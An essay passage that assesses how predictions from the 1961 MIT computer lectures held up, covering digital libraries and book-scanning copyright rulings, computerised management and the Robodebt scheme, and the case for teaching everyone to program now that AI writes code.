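Kemeny was right that scholars would search and read the literature from a distance, and those in medicine could do so first. In 1971 the US National Library of Medicine opened MEDLINE, which let people search references to medical articles from a terminal, and in 1997 it put a free version on the web. A doctor could therefore do something close to Kemeny's tranquilliser search well before 2000, though the search usually found references and summaries instead of full articles.

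He was mostly wrong about how the digital library would work. Scholars use many collections over connected networks. Libraries, publishers and companies own these collections, and no single national library holds everything. Disks replaced tape for documents that people need immediately.

His twenty years are harder to judge, because he was estimating how soon the library could work if someone paid for it, and nobody did. The estimate was about right for storage. McCarthy (1980), in *Towards a Nationally Available Complete Electronic Library*, wrote that it had been cost-effective "for some time" to put the entire Library of Congress into a computer file. In a later version of the essay, McCarthy (1983) calculated that 1,000 to 2,000 of IBM's newest disk units would hold it, and that compressing the text could reduce the storage cost to $2.50 a book. At that price, storing twenty million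 books would cost about $50 million, a small fraction of Kemeny's billion, although somebody would still have had to convert them from print.

By 2000, the year in Kemeny's title, storing a book on disk was much cheaper than keeping it on a shelf. Yet McCarthy complained in his footnotes that he still couldn't get the books he wanted online unless they were among the roughly 11,000 in a catalogue of free books. Google began scanning whole research libraries in 2004, only a few years after Kemeny's date, and had scanned more than 40 million books by 2019. For most books still in copyright, however, readers can search the text or see extracts but not read the whole book, so Kemeny's library is still incomplete.

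Kemeny's record looks different in his 1972 book, *Man and the Computer*. *Kemeny's Crystal Ball* (Michaelides, 2004), written for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, scored the book's predictions. It credited him with correctly predicting that computer memories could hold the world's largest library within a generation. He greatly underestimated gains in speed, expecting computers in 1990 to be about ten times as fast as in 1972. Michaelides put the actual increase over 25 years at 2,250 times. These results should not count for or against the 1961 lecture, because by 1972 Kemeny had spent years running a time-sharing system.

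HathiTrust has scanned the Greenberger volume, but because of copyright, users can still only search the text, not read it. Copyright on a book published in the United States in 1962 lasts until the end of 2057 if the owner renewed it.

American courts have been more willing to let organisations scan books than to let them lend the scans. A federal appeals court ruled that HathiTrust's full-text search, in 2014, and Google's search and short extracts, in 2015, were fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. In 2024 the same court ruled against the Internet Archive, which had lent scans of whole books, one loan at a time for each printed copy. Rulings on AI training in 2025 were mixed. In February a Delaware judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used the publisher Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. In June a California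 judge held that Anthropic could train language models on books and scan printed copies it had bought, but could not build a permanent library from pirated ones. Anthropic later settled that case for $1.5 billion. Another California judge ruled for Meta the same month because the authors suing it had not shown that training harmed the market for their books.

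## Did computers take over management, and did every student learn to program?

Jay Forrester knew more than most of the speakers about handing decisions to a computer. At MIT he had led the design of Whirlwind, one of the first computers fast enough to respond to events as they happened, and then worked on SAGE, the US Air Force's air-defence network. In 1956 he moved to the School of Industrial Management to study companies. In his lecture of 13 March 1961, he treated a manager's decisions as part of a feedback system, in which each decision changes the conditions for the next.

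### A firm as a feedback system

For example, suppose a shop sells 100 lamps a week and wants 200 in stock at the end of each week. At the end of each week, the manager orders as many lamps as the shop sold that week, plus any shortage in stock or minus any surplus. These lamps arrive at the start of the week after next. Then sales rise to 110 a week and stay there. The table shows what happens under this rule and under a second rule that also takes account of lamps already on the way.

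| Week | Stock, first rule | Order, first rule | Stock, second rule | Order, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 120 | 190 | 130 |
| 2 | 180 | 130 | 180 | 110 |
| 3 | 190 | 120 | 200 | 110 |
| 4 | 210 | 100 | 200 | 110 |
| 5 | 220 | 90 | 200 | 110 |
| 6 | 210 | 100 | 200 | 110 |
| 7 | 190 | 120 | 200 | 110 |
| 8 | 180 | 130 | 200 | 110 |

Under the first rule, the manager orders extra lamps in week 1, still sees a shortage in week 2 because they haven't arrived, and orders extra again. By week 5 the shop has too many. The cycle repeats every six weeks for ever, although customers changed their behaviour only once. Under the second rule, the manager makes one larger order and never has to correct it.

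Forrester called such rules policies. He wanted companies to write down the policies they really followed, simulate them on a computer, and redesign them before trying the changes on the business. Managers would then spend less time on individual decisions and more on the rules behind them.

He was right about the mistake. In 1989 John Sterman of MIT published results from a game in which each player runs one stage of a beer supply chain. On average, the teams' costs were ten times what they would have been with a sensible ordering rule, mainly because players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received.

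It was less clear whether simulation was the best remedy. Charles Holt, one of Forrester's discussants, had recently published a different method with Herbert Simon and two other economists. They estimated what a paint factory lost by holding too much stock, running short, or changing the size of its workforce, and calculated the production rule with the lowest total cost. Their method finds the best rule, but only if the costs fit a fairly simple formula. Simulation can represent a much more complicated company, though it can't prove that a policy is the best one.

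Forrester said that ten years earlier hardly any military officer would have believed a machine could assign weapons and issue commands. Officers changed their minds when air warfare became too fast for people to pass the information along. This precedent is weaker for business, where few decisions have to be made within seconds.

### What happened to middle managers

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler had made a bolder forecast in *Harvard Business Review*. They expected that by the 1980s computers would let top managers take back control of large companies. Many middle managers' jobs would become more routine and lose status and pay, while a smaller group would join the planners at the top.

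Some early evidence supported the forecasts. Myers (1965), in *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work*, reviewed how electronic data processing had affected companies so far. One of his cases was a manufacturer that supplied spare parts from 25 depots and had begun computerising its stock control in 1960. Every day the depots sent about 80,000 punched cards to head office by air. The computer ordered some 13,000 kinds of part and divided them among the depots, though staff still bought more than 12,000 faster-selling kinds.

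The company abolished 25 supervisors' posts in the depots and created three at head office. This change and a later centralisation of accounting cut 460 jobs in the field and added 210 at head office. Clerks had once updated the depots' stock records daily, but now a depot manager waited at least five working days to learn what the cards showed, and head office knew first. The managers did benefit from reports that were harder to distort, since under the old system each had suspected the others of sending in flattering figures.

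Myers described another study, of eight large companies, which found no clear trend towards centralisation. In banking, staff could make investment decisions without a senior official's review because the computer supplied the analysis. At a different company, the president used a daily computer report to telephone a foreman about small variations in performance. Superiors could therefore use the same kind of information to give junior staff more freedom or less.

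Many writers of the time expected companies to go further and run as a "total system", with one set of programs coordinating everything. John Dearden of Harvard Business School disagreed. He thought computers suited production scheduling but would do little for budgetary control, where the problem was collecting the data. The inventory system had this kind of problem when one worker counted 2,001 items and another wrote down 20,001.

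Dearden's distinction has held up well. Companies automated much of their stock control, and later the pricing of airline seats and the approval of consumer credit. These decisions recur in large numbers, and a company can soon tell whether they went well. Mamo (2011), in *Post-Industrial Engineering*, traces artificial intelligence to attempts to automate routine decisions in large organisations, so it makes sense that such decisions were automated first.

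But the number of managers and administrators in the United States more than doubled between 1983 and 2017, while employment in other occupations grew by about 44 per cent. Leavitt and Whisler correctly predicted that computers would take over much of the routine work, but they were wrong that companies would need fewer middle managers. Managers still had to deal with exceptions, negotiate with other departments and manage the staff, and they had more to discuss because information was easier to get.

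Computers have since moved into supervision. For a report published in 2025, the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries about algorithmic management, software that helps instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. About 90 per cent of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. The definition is broad, so these figures don't mean that software runs most firms. Most of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern, such as difficulty following a tool's logic or uncertainty about who was accountable for a mistake.

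Using newer AI doesn't guarantee a financial gain either. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39 per cent reported any effect on operating profit. These figures are managers' own estimates, and many of the firms had only just started using AI.

### Decisions that outsiders cannot check

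C. P. Snow worried about decisions that most people could not check. In lectures at Harvard in 1960, he warned that in advanced societies "the cardinal choices have to be made by a handful of men", as quoted by the blog Chicago Boyz (2014). He added that these men made the choices in secret, which was half of his complaint, but the shorter version in BBC's *A Point of View* omits it. The ministers who formally made these choices could not judge the science, so a scientific adviser might in effect decide for them.

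Snow's main example was Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, who in 1942 estimated how many German houses British bombers could destroy. Two other scientists thought the estimate was five or six times too high, but the government followed Lindemann. Snow wrote that the survey after the war showed the estimate had been ten times too high. The Spectator (1961), reviewing the Harvard lectures that April, accepted that some decisions had to be secret, for security or because so few people could understand the subject.

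At MIT three weeks later, Snow repeated the warning to an audience that included many of the experts he had in mind. He feared that a handful of people with no connection to the will of society would make secret decisions affecting everyone's lives. One of his discussants, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, had warned of a related danger in *Science* the year before. He argued that if a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

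Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used between 2015 and 2019 to claim back welfare payments, is a good test of both warnings. A person's entitlement depended on their income each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. Unless the person supplied better evidence, the scheme spread the total evenly over the period the employer had reported.

Someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Averaging the $26,000 in earnings over the year's 26 fortnights makes it look as though the person earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and so owes money. The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

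The Royal Commission's 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal to cabinet said no new legislation was necessary. Officials later misled the ombudsman who investigated the scheme.

Snow was right that a few people could make a harmful decision out of public view. But he expected the difficulty of the science to keep outsiders from checking it, and people can see the flaw in this average without scientific training. Many who received the letters saw it immediately and then had to prove it, sometimes with payslips several years old. The case fits Wiener's warning better, because the computer quickly and accurately carried out instructions that were wrong.

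The commission recommended that the government explain automated decisions in plain language and make the rules and algorithms available for experts to examine. This helps only if enough people outside the government know how to examine them.

### A first course for everyone

Alan Perlis wanted every university student to learn to program. In the version of his lecture that Computers and Automation printed, he proposed that science and engineering students take a programming course in their first year. Together with mathematics and English, the course would be responsible for their basic literacy. Liberal arts students could wait until their second year.

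Perlis was already trying it at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. A first group of 46 students had taken one term and were continuing into a second, and another 200 had started that spring. Each student was expected to write about 20 programs a term, nearly 5,000 in all, so Perlis had the computer mark them and keep the grades. It could not reliably identify what a student had misunderstood, a task he called "incredibly complex".

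Perlis thought existing courses taught the wrong things. Some showed students how to use the computer for one application at a time, and others treated it as an aid to numerical analysis, the study of approximate methods of calculation. He thought a course in a programming language was little better, because a student could become fluent and still not know "what computation is all about". His own course would use a language only as a convenient way to describe processes.

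He listed nine things to teach, several of which can be explained without a computer. He wanted students to learn to write one general procedure, such as a method for sorting any number of names, instead of a separate one for 100 names. They should build complicated procedures out of simpler ones, and see that a procedure can use itself as one of its steps. They should also be able to prove that a procedure does its job, and to provide for every case, however unlikely.

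Later research showed that the last of these takes a lot of teaching. *Paving the Way for Computational Thinking* (Guzdial, 2008) describes an experiment in which Lance Miller asked people to write instructions for sorting through employees' files. Some wrote what to do if a condition was met, but nobody wrote what to do if it wasn't. When Miller gave similar instructions to other people, they filled in the gaps and said that "of course" one just moved on to the next file. In a conventional computer program, someone has to specify that step.

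Peter Elias, a discussant, doubted that the course would be needed for long, because he thought another ten years or so of teaching programming might produce languages so natural that later students would have almost nothing to learn. J. C. R. Licklider, the other discussant, joked in reply that the first apes to try talking had probably found language boring and hoped a few of them would work it out for the rest. He thought people might one day write better poetry in computer languages than anyone had written in English.

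Grace Hopper, a discussant at George Brown's lecture on programming two months later, had already begun work in the direction Elias described. In the 1950s she led the development of a language that let businesses write instructions with English words. It strongly influenced COBOL, which appeared in 1960 and became the standard language for business. COBOL resembled English, but programmers still had to follow its grammar exactly and plan every step.

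### How far programming spread

Perlis's most specific technical idea was a "technician", a program that would do the tedious algebra and calculus in a student's problems and help find proofs. Such a program was closer than his audience may have realised, as James Slagle finished a doctoral thesis at MIT that spring on a program that solved 84 of 86 calculus problems, most of them from MIT examinations. According to *Teaching Programming for Mathematical Scientists* (2020), software of this kind was among the earliest and most successful products of MIT's AI work and has had a significant effect on mathematics education. Perlis was right about both the outcome and the method, because the software works mainly by applying rules that people wrote. But he expected students to help build their technician, and nearly all of them now use one that someone else made.

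He also predicted that within a few years computers would be essential to university research in the physical sciences, psychology and economics, and they soon were. The course for everyone was a proposal, not a forecast, but in a 1981 talk reprinted in the biography *Alan J. Perlis*, he recalled that computer scientists in the 1950s had imagined a world in which everyone would be computer literate.

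John Kemeny, another of the 1961 speakers, came closest at first to having every student learn to program. After he and Thomas Kurtz introduced the simple language BASIC at Dartmouth in 1964, about 80 per cent of the students in the next few entering classes learned to use it. Georgia Tech has required every undergraduate to take a computing course since 1999, but most universities have no such rule. Computer science instead grew into a large subject of its own. American universities awarded about 2,400 bachelor's degrees in computing in 1971 and more than 108,000 in 2022, though that was still only about one in twenty of all bachelor's degrees.

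Schools have gone further in some countries. In 2014, England made computing, including programming, part of its national curriculum from the age of five. In the United States, *The Importance of Computing Education Research* (Cooper, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) reported that New York, San Francisco and Oakland planned to offer computer science at every age, though it would be optional in high school. According to the education group Code.org, 60 per cent of American public high schools offered a basic computer science course in 2024, but only about 6 per cent of students took one that year. Eleven states had made such a course a graduation requirement.

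Perlis himself identified one reason most people never needed to program. In the 1981 talk he predicted that computers would "sink beneath notice", as electric motors had. People own many motors without knowing how to build one, and they can buy software that does most of what they want.

Mark Guzdial, who taught at Georgia Tech and is probably the best-known advocate of computing for everyone, thinks this leaves people too dependent on the programs they happen to have. A dean of architecture once told him that the school taught each advanced course in three groups, one for each main drawing program. Students learned one program and never discovered that all three worked much the same way.

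Guzdial has done more than anyone to revive the 1961 lectures as an argument for teaching programming. He credits Perlis with the goal of teaching everyone on campus, and often cites Snow's MIT lecture for the political argument that people who don't understand computing leave decisions about it to those who do. The two lectures make a stronger case together than either does alone, but Guzdial combined them later. Snow discussed science and government in general, while Perlis justified his course mainly by what it would do for students' thinking. *Programming for All* (2021) argues more narrowly that everyone should understand what programs are, as distinct from becoming skilled at writing them.

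### When AI writes the program

Elias's objection has returned in a much stronger form, because language models can now write, test and correct a whole program from a description in ordinary English. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for the most relaxed way of using them, in which a person describes what the program should do and hardly looks at the code. Elias predicted the outcome correctly but expected it roughly half a century too soon. He also thought it would come from better programming languages, whereas programming languages are still in use and AI translates English into them.

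The argument that everyone should program in order to get a job has weakened. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to study employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. They found in 2025 that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain part of the fall. Perlis never argued that every student would become a programmer.

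His own argument holds up better, because a person who asks for a program still has to decide what it should do. Miller's volunteers left out half of the cases when they wrote instructions in English. A language model can usually guess what they meant, as Miller's human readers did, but a sensible guess may not be what the person wants. Even if an AI system had written Robodebt's program flawlessly, averaging people's incomes would still have produced false debts.

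It also matters whether people who rely on AI still learn how procedures work. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment for the AI company Anthropic in which 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, had to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who could use an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Those who asked the assistant to explain the ideas did better than those who had it write the code. The experiment was small, tested people straight after a short task, and involved people who could already program.

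Perlis's students may therefore need less practice writing code than he thought, and more practice describing exactly what they want and checking what they get. It is much less certain that a compulsory course would teach this to everyone. Even before AI wrote much code, Cooper and his colleagues admitted that researchers knew very little about how best to teach the students they already had.
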